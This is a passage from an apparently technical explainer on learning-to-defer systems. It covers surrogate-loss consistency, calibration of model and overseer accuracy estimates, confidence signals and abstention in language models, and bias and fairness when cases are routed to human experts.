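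The same thing happens with several overseers. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives each overseer a separate class and proves an H-consistency bound that weakens as overseers are added. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) then found losses for this setting that are also realizable-consistent, provided the smooth function stays bounded, which excludes the logarithm. They tested the linear version with two simulated specialists on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy was 96.1%, against 95.8% and 95.9% for two older losses, but the new loss deferred 73% of cases, while the older ones deferred 21% and 35%.

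These experiments include no penalty for deferring. If the model and an overseer are both right about a case, the system loss is zero whoever answers, so consistency doesn't favour either of them. If the overseers were people, choosing one of these losses over the other would more than triple their work for a gain of 0.3 points. To keep the deferral rate down, a designer has to add a penalty for deferring to the loss.

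### Fees, crowds and underfitting

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues showed in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that existing losses encourage underfitting when they include a penalty for deferring, meaning that the network fails to learn even the patterns in its own training data.

The reason is how the extra-class loss includes a fee. If the fee is c, the worst outcome is a wrong answer from the overseer, which has a loss of 1 + c. One common form of the loss gives each option a weight equal to 1 + c minus the loss from choosing it. The correct label then has weight 1 + c, and every wrong label has weight c instead of zero. Averaged over cases with the same x, each label has weight η + c and deferral has weight q. Deferral therefore has the largest weight exactly when q − c exceeds the largest η, so the largest weight still identifies the best decision and the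 loss remains consistent.

With three labels, the extra weight is harmless. In the earlier example with a fee of 0.1, the target values become 0.33, 0.19 and 0.10 for the labels and 0.38 for deferral. With 1,000 labels, the same fee adds 0.1 a thousand times. The weights then total 101.8, and about 98% of that is the constant added to every label, plausible or not. The most likely label has a target of 0.69% and deferral has 0.79%. An ideal network with unlimited data could distinguish these targets, but a real one has to learn from small differences between nearly equal values.

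Adding overseers brings the labels' targets closer together, even when there is no fee. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *When More Experts Hurt* that with one class per overseer, the denominator of each target is 1 plus the sum of the overseers' chances of being right. In the three-label example, the targets of the two likeliest labels differ by 0.17 with one overseer, but by only 0.03 with ten overseers who are each right 80% of the time. The team also trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept adding simulated dog specialists, each best at five different breeds. The system's accuracy fell even though each addition increased the specialists' combined knowledge.

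In each case, their remedy counts only the highest-scoring overseer among those who were right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this remedy treats the other overseers who were right like a wrong label, so each training step lowers their scores. An overseer's small early lead can then become permanent. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, a model trained with the remedy never chose a rare specialist in cases where a model trained with an alternative loss chose that specialist 99% of the time.

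Montreuil and colleagues trace all these problems to putting labels and overseers in one softmax. Only one label can be correct, so the label probabilities must add up to 1, but several overseers can be right at once. Their method instead trains an ordinary softmax for the labels and, for each overseer, a separate estimate of the probability that the overseer will be right. The router then compares the largest label probability with the largest overseer estimate. In the three-label example, the targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the labels and 0.8 for the overseer, and adding more overseers doesn't change them.

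This is close to the comparison of confidence estimates that Mozannar and Sontag tried to improve on in 2020. It is safe in theory because both estimates depend on everything the router sees. One difference is that the label and overseer estimates can share most of a network, so the method need not double the training.

In the team's CIFAR-10 test with 32 simulated overseers who largely duplicated each other, the separated loss reached 91.9% accuracy, while a classifier that could not defer reached 90.8%. The extra-class loss fell to 71.2%. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's linear loss, for which they had proved all three guarantees, did worst, with a system accuracy of 70.3%. Its classifier was right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing among ten categories. The gradient of this loss almost vanishes when the network gives little probability to any good option, so training can stall near the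 start. In their own experiments, the same loss trained well with two specialists instead of many near-copies, so the failure depends on the setting.

The differences were much smaller with real people. On photographs labelled by crowd workers, the separated loss reached 96.2% and the extra-class loss about 95.6%. Large crowds of redundant overseers are a severe test that most organisations that defer to people would not recreate.

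### Overseers who receive advice

A fraud analyst might do better with a customer's payment history, while a colleague might not need it. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that chooses both who decides and which extra information that expert gets, before the router has seen the information. The best choice is the pairing of expert and information source with the lowest expected loss, including fees.

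Multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source is an obvious but inconsistent way to train such a router. Suppose the first expert has an expected loss of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second has 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert, without advice. With exponential losses, the product method scores each expert at twice the square root of the product of its two expected losses, which gives 0.60 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The method picks the second expert because the first expert's high loss with advice raises its score, even though the right choice doesn't use advice.

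Treating each pairing as its own class restores consistency but can waste data. Buying every source for every training record is expensive, so most records will lack some sources. If each record includes one source out of four, the standard correction multiplies that source's contribution by four and counts the missing ones as zero. The estimated loss for a source then varies with the number of records that happened to include it, even if the errors made with it are always the same.

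The team's alternative uses one reference expert's unaided answer, which every record contains. Suppose a pairing errs in 10% of cases when the reference expert is right and 60% when the reference expert is wrong. If the reference expert errs in 20% of cases, the pairing's error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 20%. All the records help to estimate the reference expert's error rate, and only the two conditional rates depend on the purchased information. In a simulation where a quarter of the records included the source, this method cut the variance of the estimate by 47.5% compared with averaging only those records. On a fact-checking task with full data, its loss was only slightly lower than that of the extra-class approach, at 0.576 against 0.584. All the experts in these tests were AI models, which can answer the same question afresh with each new source, unlike a person who has already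 seen the case.

### Training together or adding a router later

Most of the losses discussed so far are used to train the model and the router together, in one stage. In two-stage training, the model is already trained and only the router learns. This is the usual situation for a deployed language model. Soen and colleagues study only two-stage training, because retraining a large pretrained model can be prohibitively expensive.

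With unlimited data and a network that could represent any function, training the model and router together or separately would give the same result, because the best label for a case doesn't depend on who else might answer it. Training them together helps only when data or model capacity is limited. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of a large group of cases that the overseer handles perfectly but no linear boundary can separate, and a smaller group that a linear boundary separates well. A linear model trained on all the cases fits neither group, but one trained with the router can leave the large group to the overseer and classify the small one correctly.

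In 200 simulated versions of this problem, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only after Mozannar and Sontag changed their loss to give the labels no weight on cases the overseer got right. The ordinary extra-class loss did no better than separate training, for the same reason it fails in the straight-line example.

Larger networks seem to have less need to conserve capacity. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues used their separated loss to train different networks for the labels and the overseers on small pictures of clothing. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between training the networks together and training them separately. Letting the two parts share a network, which requires training them together, added about 0.4 points.

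Two-stage training also avoids the hardness result. When the model is fixed and there is no penalty for asking the overseer, the choice of router depends only on the cases where exactly one of the model and the overseer is right. These cases serve as labelled examples for an ordinary binary classifier, so if a perfect linear router exists, linear programming can find it. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) showed that for a fixed model and one overseer, a standard logistic loss weighted by each side's errors has all three guarantees. To prove this for three or more candidates, they assume that at most one candidate is right on any case. That may hold for narrow specialists, but not for competent reviewers, who agree on most cases.

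A language model that writes free text has no short list of labels, so a designer can't add "defer" as one more. A separate router can instead learn when to defer from records of whether the model's answer and the overseer's answer were acceptable. Using a separate router also keeps the penalty for deferring out of the model's training, which is partly why Narasimhan and colleagues proposed two stages. They train the model first, then fit a function that defers a case when the model's chance of error exceeds the expected loss from using the expert.

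All guarantees for a two-stage router are relative to the model it was given. If that model and the overseer are both poor on some kind of case, the router can only choose the less bad of the two, whereas joint training might have improved the model on those cases. But a jointly trained model that learned to leave certain cases to one overseer may be useless on them when an overseer with different strengths takes over. With a separate router, the designer can retrain only the router.

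### What consistency does not guarantee

Consistency describes what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum over the whole population of cases. A designer has only a finite sample, and the part that is useful for deferral can be very small. Mozannar and Sontag, and later Mozannar and colleagues, proved finite-sample bounds that depend on both the total number of cases and the number the overseer got wrong. If the overseer errs 2% of the time, only 200 of 10,000 records show where that person fails.

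Training also requires records of the expert's decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) points out that consistency analyses generally assume that the expert's answers and costs are available for training, or that obtaining them needs no budget. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 training photographs, so they trained a network to predict where people err and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the method that compares confidence estimates. How well this approach works depends on how closely the predicted errors match the real ones.

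The theorems also assume no distribution shift. If a clinic starts seeing older patients, the values of η and q that the network learned may be wrong for them, no matter how close training came to the minimum.

The overseer can change while the cases stay the same. Suppose the overseer in the three-label example tires or is replaced, and accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The network still gives deferral 0.44 and the most likely label 0.33, so it keeps deferring. Each referral then lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 50%, and this can't be detected from the system's outputs. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) drops the usual assumption of a fixed expert and proves bounds for a router that keeps learning while its experts vary.

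## How a model estimates its own chance of error

A router can send a case to the right place and still estimate the probabilities wrongly, because consistency guarantees only the routing choice. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on a certain kind of scan and the overseer has an 80% chance. A router that estimates these chances at 65% and 99% defers to the overseer, as does one that estimates them correctly.

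An auditor who used the first router's estimates would expect 10 errors in 1,000 such deferred scans, but the true figure is 200. The wrong estimates also lead to wrong decisions if each deferral carries a penalty of 0.25. The best rule then does not defer, because 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 is less than 0.60. The first router still defers, because its estimates give 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74, which is more than 0.65.

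### Estimates above 100%

The extra-class loss is prone to this kind of error. Recovering the overseer's chance of being right, q, from the deferral output p means reversing the formula p = q/(1 + q):

q = p/(1 − p).

An output of 0.50 therefore means that the overseer is always right, and any higher output implies an impossible accuracy of more than 100%. The best value of p never exceeds one half, but softmax can produce any value up to 1, and neural networks tend towards overconfidence. A network that puts 0.98 on deferral to a perfect overseer makes the correct decision, but that output implies that the overseer is right 4,900% of the time.

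In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) simulated an overseer for the CIFAR-10 photographs who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The estimate was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

Rounding estimates above 100% down to 100% doesn't solve the problem, because it treats the overseer as certain to be right in all of those cases. Verma and Nalisnick measured the result by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated probability and actual frequency across groups of cases with similar estimates, weighted by group size. The error was 7.58% with rounding, compared with 37% in a related simulation that used p itself as the estimate.

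In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) proved that the same flaw affects any loss of this family that treats deferral as interchangeable with the labels, and concluded that softmax is not the cause. The label probabilities must sum to one, but the overseer's accuracy is not part of that sum. Such a loss therefore always has an unbounded estimate, and any bounded version is the same estimate with its impossible values overwritten.

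### Two repairs

Verma and Nalisnick's fix, one-versus-all training, replaces the single softmax with K + 1 yes-or-no predictions. K of them estimate whether each label is correct, and the last estimates whether the overseer will be right. Each score g passes through 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The system still chooses the option with the highest score. The loss is Bayes-consistent, and at its minimum the overseer output equals the overseer's true accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the calibration error fell from 7.58% to 3.01%. However, the label outputs need not add up to 1, so only the probability of the most likely label is usable. The method may also do worse when data are scarce or some categories are rare.

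Cao and colleagues kept softmax for the labels and changed the deferral output. Let a be the exponential of the top label's score, r the sum of the exponentials for the other labels, and d the exponential of the deferral score. The two quantities to compare are then

top label's probability = a/(a + r), overseer's accuracy = d/(d + r).

Both estimates lie between 0 and 1. They have the same form, so the overseer's estimate is higher exactly when d is greater than a. In the earlier three-label example, a = 0.6, r = 0.4 and d = 1.6 give the correct values of 0.6 and 0.8.

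This asymmetric softmax is also consistent, and it recovers every label's probability and the overseer's accuracy. If training brings the loss within ε of its minimum, both the system's error rate and the model's own error rate over all cases are within √(2ε) of the best possible. The model can therefore still be used on the cases it defers if nobody is available to take them.

In a test with 100 categories of photographs and a simulated overseer who was 94% accurate on 60 of them, the calibration error was 11.1% for the extra-class loss, 7.3% for one-versus-all and 6.0% for the asymmetric softmax. The systems' error rates were within a percentage point of each other, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. On a photograph data set where the overseer's answers were based on those of real people, the calibration errors were 22.9%, 11.6% and 8.1%, in the same order. Even the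 smallest of these is large for an auditor, and the theorem doesn't rule it out, because training on limited data never quite reaches the minimum of the loss.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration measures whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, while discrimination measures whether its right answers get higher scores than its wrong ones. A model that is right on 70% of cases and reports 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that score to choose which cases to send to a human. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

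*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes an overconfident model. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then attempted them. On the 87 valid problems, its average stated chance was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its estimates still had an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 would mean they ranked the problems no better than chance. The model settled 24% of the problems to which it had given a chance of at least 75%, and 7% of the rest. Nine successes are too few to estimate the AUROC precisely, and the team did not fix the amount of effort per problem. A mathematician could reasonably use such scores to decide what to try first, but if a router had left the model every problem it scored at 80% or more, the model would have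 kept nine problems and failed on six.

If a score discriminates but is badly calibrated, a designer can often repair it with held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that played no part in training. Isotonic regression is a common method. It sorts the held-out cases by score and finds the mapping from scores to probabilities that fits the outcomes best, on the condition that a higher score never maps to a lower probability. Where the observed frequencies fall as the score rises, it merges neighbouring groups and gives them their joint average. Applied to the conjectures, grouped in bands, it would work like this:

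| Stated chance | Problems | Settled | Share settled | Recalibrated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 33.3% |

The top two bands are out of order, so the method merges them into one group with three successes in nine cases. A real application would need far more cases and a separate set to test the result.

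Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, so it can't make a score separate right answers from wrong ones if it didn't before. If the model reports 70% for everything, the recalibrated score is also a single number. A score can also be calibrated on average and still be badly off for particular groups. Answers with 80% confidence may be right 95% of the time at one clinic and 65% at another. The mapping from raw to recalibrated scores can go out of date when conditions change. Verma and Nalisnick knew of no general way to fit such a mapping for a model trained with the extra-class loss, partly because the model's outputs all depend on each other.

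### Signals from language models

For a language model that writes free text, a router has to find some other signal of the chance of being right.

The estimate that adds the least computation, almost none, is the probability of the text itself. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities, or averaging their logarithms, gives a score for the whole answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders often can't get these probabilities for commercial models. The score also measures how likely the wording is, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this differs from the probability of being correct. If a model could write a correct date in three ways, it splits the probability among them, so each may score lower than a popular misconception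 with one standard wording.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and something has to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method works well when the model is making up an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. But a model can also repeat a mistake. When the same team asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered two or three in all ten trials, so at least five answers agreed on a wrong number.

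*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of agreement, in which four models answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if the two answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but a quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong.

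The accuracy at each level of agreement therefore has to be estimated from data. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a router learns it from the answers of experts who review deferred questions. This is difficult because the feedback is selective, meaning the router gets expert answers only on questions it defers. If the first few reviews at some level happen to look good, the router may stop deferring at that level and never receive the answers that would correct its estimate.

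A router can also ask the model how confident it is in its answer. Stated confidence needs only a few more words of output and works with any model, but it may depend more on how the prompt is worded than on how likely the answer is to be right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested it on 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time gives a baseline score of 0.1875. The models ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and five of them did worse than this baseline. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right,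 so these differences are not purely differences in calibration.

The spread of the stated probabilities also matters. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, which leaves a router few useful places for a threshold. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found something similar in question-answering agents from six companies. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one condition, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. When the relevant evidence was harder to find, 72% of the wrong answers from the six companies' agents had a confidence of 80 or more, so a router with a threshold of 80 would have let most of the errors through. That figure alone doesn't measure discrimination, since the right answers may have had even higher scores.

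A designer can train a small classifier to predict whether a model's answer is wrong from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The classifier adds little computation, but training it requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It may detect information that is missing from the model's text. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet their responses often don't indicate that a problem is unsolvable.

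*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes whether a problem has a solution from whether a particular model will find it. It also describes a source of error for classifiers that read a model's activations partway through its reasoning. The model may have a correct answer at that point and later replace it with a wrong one, or the reverse. A classifier that accurately judges the intermediate answer can therefore lead to a wrong routing decision, because that decision should depend on the final answer.

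### How reasoning training affects confidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same answer gets the same reward whether the model states 99% confidence or 55%, so this training doesn't teach the model to state its confidence accurately.

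*RL-ARC* (2026) is one of several methods that use the Brier score to include the model's stated confidence in its reward. Suppose the model is right on 60% of a certain kind of problem. Stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40. The average penalty is lowest at 60%, so the model gets the most reward by reporting its confidence honestly. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

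Such a reward helps only if the model expresses a range of confidence levels during training. Reasoning models tend to repeat a few levels at first, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this limits what they can learn from the reward. The paper adds a preliminary round of training in which the target confidence for each problem comes from the model's own repeated attempts at it. This improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

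It isn't clear that more reasoning makes confidence worse in general. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement over low effort may come from better accuracy. The evidence against reasoning is stronger when the right response is not to answer.

### Declining to answer

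A router can use a model's "I don't know" as a signal, but that signal has no adjustable threshold. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets that include more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. One such question asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones in the same family.

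The team then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics problems with necessary information removed. The models often made up the missing details. They expressed uncertainty more often in their working than in their final answers, so a router that read only the answer would miss the uncertainty in the working. Giving one of the models more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear pattern.

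These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the automatic judge that decided whether a response was an abstention was right 88% of the time. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, which suggests that part of the problem was habit rather than ability. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicted their behaviour on rare real ones, which is a reason to take artificial questions seriously.

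Newer models still have difficulty when they have to act as well as answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and one it should decline. The models handled between 33.0% and 59.5% of the pairs correctly. On average, they did 21 percentage points better on the tasks they should carry out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same overall score, but Gemini was better at acting correctly (90.5% of cases, against 76.5% for Opus) and Opus was better at declining correctly (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). A designer who looked only at the overall score would miss that Gemini needs a stricter router than Opus.

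### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers teach models to guess by the way they grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores 0. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

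In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nearly all use this kind of grading. A comparison of two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions shows the effect. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

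"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting a penalty L for each wrong answer and stating that penalty in the question. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9. This is Chow's rule, with the threshold written into the question instead of built into the machine. Stating the penalty also lets the same model answer at lower confidence in a quiz than in a hospital.

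The team tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each had a negative total score, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. Adding the consistency check between two answers improved scores at every penalty, whereas the same check had lowered them under ordinary grading.

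This experiment supports the claim that ordinary grading discourages developers from adopting a useful safeguard. It doesn't test whether a model trained under the new grading would learn better judgement, because the team changed only the instructions and the scoring. The negative scores show that telling one of these models to answer only when it is 90% sure does not produce answers that are 90% right, so a designer still has to measure the model's accuracy on held-out cases and use that to set the threshold.

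## Experts who err, are biased, or change when a case is handed to them

The best rule also requires h(x), the overseer's chance of being right on a given case. Records of human accuracy are usually limited. They may also come from people who worked without a model, and those people may behave differently once a model starts passing them cases.

### Estimating a person's accuracy from few answers

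Suppose a bank has checked 50 past decisions by each of two fraud analysts. In the long run one is right 90% of the time and the other 85%, but the weaker analyst will look better by chance in roughly one such sample in five. Routing also requires knowing who is good at which kind of case. If there are five equally common kinds, the bank has only about ten decisions per analyst for each, and choosing between the analysts on that evidence is not much better than guessing.

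Alves and colleagues point out that usually only one or a few members of a team have judged any given past case. They therefore use a single model for the whole team, which takes the details of a case and the identity of an analyst and estimates the chance that the analyst will be right. The model can learn from everyone's records that a certain kind of application is hard, and use the analyst's identity to adjust for individual strengths. In tests with teams of nine synthetic analysts, each with about 2,900 past decisions, the full system reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

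The simulation assigned past cases to analysts at random, which made the analysts easy to compare. In a real bank, a manager may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record then looks worse than it should unless the data capture what made those cases hard. The simulated analysts' errors also followed a formula based on the details of each application, and real people's errors may be harder to predict.

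Another remedy, used by Mozannar and Sontag, is to fill in the missing human answers with predictions, but yes-or-no predictions can overstate the overseer's accuracy. If an overseer is right on 80% of a certain kind of scan, the best yes-or-no prediction is that they are right on every one, so their accuracy in the completed records is 100%. A router trained on those records will defer such scans to the overseer even if the model is right on 90% of them. Entering the estimated probability, 0.8, avoids this. The extra-class loss can use a probability as easily as a 0 or 1, because it only multiplies the entry by a logarithm.

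A new overseer has no track record. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) trained a router on many experts so that it could adjust to a new one from a small set of their answers. One version gives more weight to past answers on cases that resemble the current one. If a dermatologist has labelled 20 lesions and made most of their mistakes on the non-pigmented ones, the router lowers its estimate of their accuracy on similar lesions without retraining. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also describes each expert by a few past decisions, and uses that description to fill in missing answers and adapt to new people. A few answers can show which of the training experts a newcomer resembles, but they are unlikely to reveal a weakness that none of those experts had.

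### When the correct answer is another expert's opinion

To score an overseer, a designer needs the correct answer, which often comes from other people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied the treatment of hospital patients with severe breathing problems. At least four physicians reviewed each patient's record and rated how likely each possible cause was, and the average rating determined the "true" diagnosis. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used wildlife photographs and treated the consensus of several volunteers as the correct answer. In an earlier check of that project, volunteers and specialists agreed on 96% of images.

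Errors in the reference answers distort the comparison between model and overseer. Suppose the panel that supplies those answers is right on 96% of yes-or-no cases and an overseer on 97%, with independent errors. They agree on 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03, or 93.2% of cases, so the overseer appears almost four points less accurate than they are. A model trained on the panel's answers may learn the panel's habitual mistakes and get credit for repeating them. The router then leaves too many cases with the model. If the overseer trained alongside the panel and shares its mistakes, the distortion favors the overseer instead. The records alone can't show which of these is happening, so it helps to have an independent outcome, such as a biopsy result, for at least a sample of cases.

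The problem is worse when the overseers' own decisions become the training answers. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) analyses a set of experts who each judge one group of people perfectly and guess about the other. If 80% of the experts guess about group A and 20% guess about group B, a randomly chosen expert is right on 60% of cases from group A and 90% from group B. A router that learns from these decisions can inherit the majority's bias, because experts who share it tend to confirm one another. The paper proposes giving the router outside information at the start about which experts suit which group. The proof requires that, for each group, accurate experts have more than half of the router's initial trust.

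### How deferral can harm one group

Even when error rates are known exactly, a router that raises overall accuracy can increase the errors for some people. Suppose there are 1,000 borderline loan applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. The model is right 70% of the time for each group. The overseer is right 85% of the time for group A but only 60% for group B, which is 80% overall. A router that doesn't distinguish between the groups compares 80% with 70% and sends every application to the overseer, which lowers accuracy for group B from 70% to 60%.

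| Arrangement | Errors, group A | Errors, group B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides all | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Overseer decides all | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Overseer decides group A only | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Error rates at most 5 points apart | 200 | 60 | 260 |

Deferring every application to the overseer removes 100 errors overall but adds 20 in group B, a third more than before. A router that takes group membership into account minimizes errors by deferring only group A's applications, and this makes neither group worse off. The gap in error rates still grows from zero to 15 percentage points, because only group A benefits from the overseer. To keep the gap within 5 points, the router would have to leave two thirds of group A's applications to the less accurate model, which would add 80 errors without helping anyone in group B. Reducing the errors in group B would require a better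 model or a better overseer for those applications.

A system can also be unfair even when the model and the overseer are each fair. Charusaie and Samadi give an example with four applicants who all deserve a yes, two in group A and two in group B. In group A, the model approves only the first applicant and the overseer approves only the second. In group B, both approve only the first. The model and the overseer therefore each approve half of the deserving applicants in each group, which satisfies a criterion called equality of opportunity. The most accurate router gets both applicants in group A approved, but no router can get more than one approved in group B. Any router that is right more than half the time overall must therefore break the criterion.

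### Fairness penalties and constraints

To counter bias in the overseer, Madras and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the average of the gaps between groups in false positive rate and false negative rate, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. Because the penalty applies to the whole system's decisions, the model can learn to compensate for a biased overseer by deferring at different rates for different groups.

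They tested this on predictions of reoffending, with race as the protected attribute, and on predictions of patients' ill health, with age. With a simulated overseer trained to be strongly biased, the deferring system achieved better combinations of accuracy and fairness than one that learned only to abstain. In a further test, they randomly reversed the overseer's answers 30% of the time for one subgroup. This overseer was less accurate than the model on average, but the best deferring systems were more accurate than both. These systems sent the overseer fewer cases from the subgroup with reversed answers and more from the other. In this test, the most accurate systems overall also had the highest accuracy on the worst-served subgroup.

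A penalty has the drawback that its weight doesn't correspond to any particular gap. The designer has to train many systems with different weights and see what gap each one produces. Charusaie and Samadi instead let the designer state the largest acceptable gap, and they derived the most accurate rule that respects it. For demographic parity, which requires similar rates of yes in both groups, the rule adjusts the score of each option by an amount t:

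- "no" scores the chance that no is correct
- "yes" scores the chance that yes is correct, minus t
- deferral scores the overseer's chance of being right, minus t times the chance that the overseer says yes

The system takes the option with the highest score. The value of t is positive for the group that would otherwise receive too many yeses and negative for the other group. Suppose yes is correct with probability 0.60, and the overseer is right with probability 0.62 and says yes half the time. Without the constraint, the system defers. With t = 0.1, yes scores 0.50 and deferral 0.57, so the system still defers. With t = −0.1, yes scores 0.70 and deferral 0.67, so the system approves the application itself. Two people for whom yes is equally likely to be correct are therefore treated differently because of their group, which discrimination law may restrict.

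This rule needs estimates of how often the overseer says yes and how often the overseer is right. The adjustment changes the model's own answers too, so a designer can't first make the model fair and then add a router. In a test on reoffending, with real human judgments for 1,000 defendants, the rule reached smaller gaps than two earlier methods, but was not necessarily more accurate where fairness didn't matter. On a much larger set of income data, with a simulated overseer who was right for 85% of white people and 60% of others, the system stayed within its limits on new cases, and its accuracy increased as the team loosened those limits.

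### Errors that people and models share

Deferral helps group A in the four-applicant example because the model and the overseer make different mistakes there. It doesn't help group B, where they make the same mistake. Shared mistakes also limit the gain from deferral when fairness is not an issue. In Bondi and colleagues' study, the task was to say whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model was right on 97.2% of a test set and individual people on 96.1%. A perfect router, which always chose whoever was right, would have reached 99.4%.

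The remaining 0.6% are images on which both were wrong. If their errors had been independent, this share would have been about 0.1% (2.8% of 3.9%), so shared errors were more than five times as common as expected by chance. An animal that is far away or well camouflaged is hard for anyone to see. The overlap was most damaging on the images the model deferred. When people did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the deferred images that the model would have got right, but on only 50.5% of those it would have got wrong, which is about what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question.

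### Telling people that the model has deferred

Most evaluations of deferral take human answers from old records and assume that people would give the same answers when a model defers those cases to them. Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people recruited online. After training that included ten practice images with the model's help, each person judged 80 images that the model had deferred. Each person saw 20 images with each of four versions of the message above the image, which stated that the model had deferred, gave the model's prediction, did both, or did neither.

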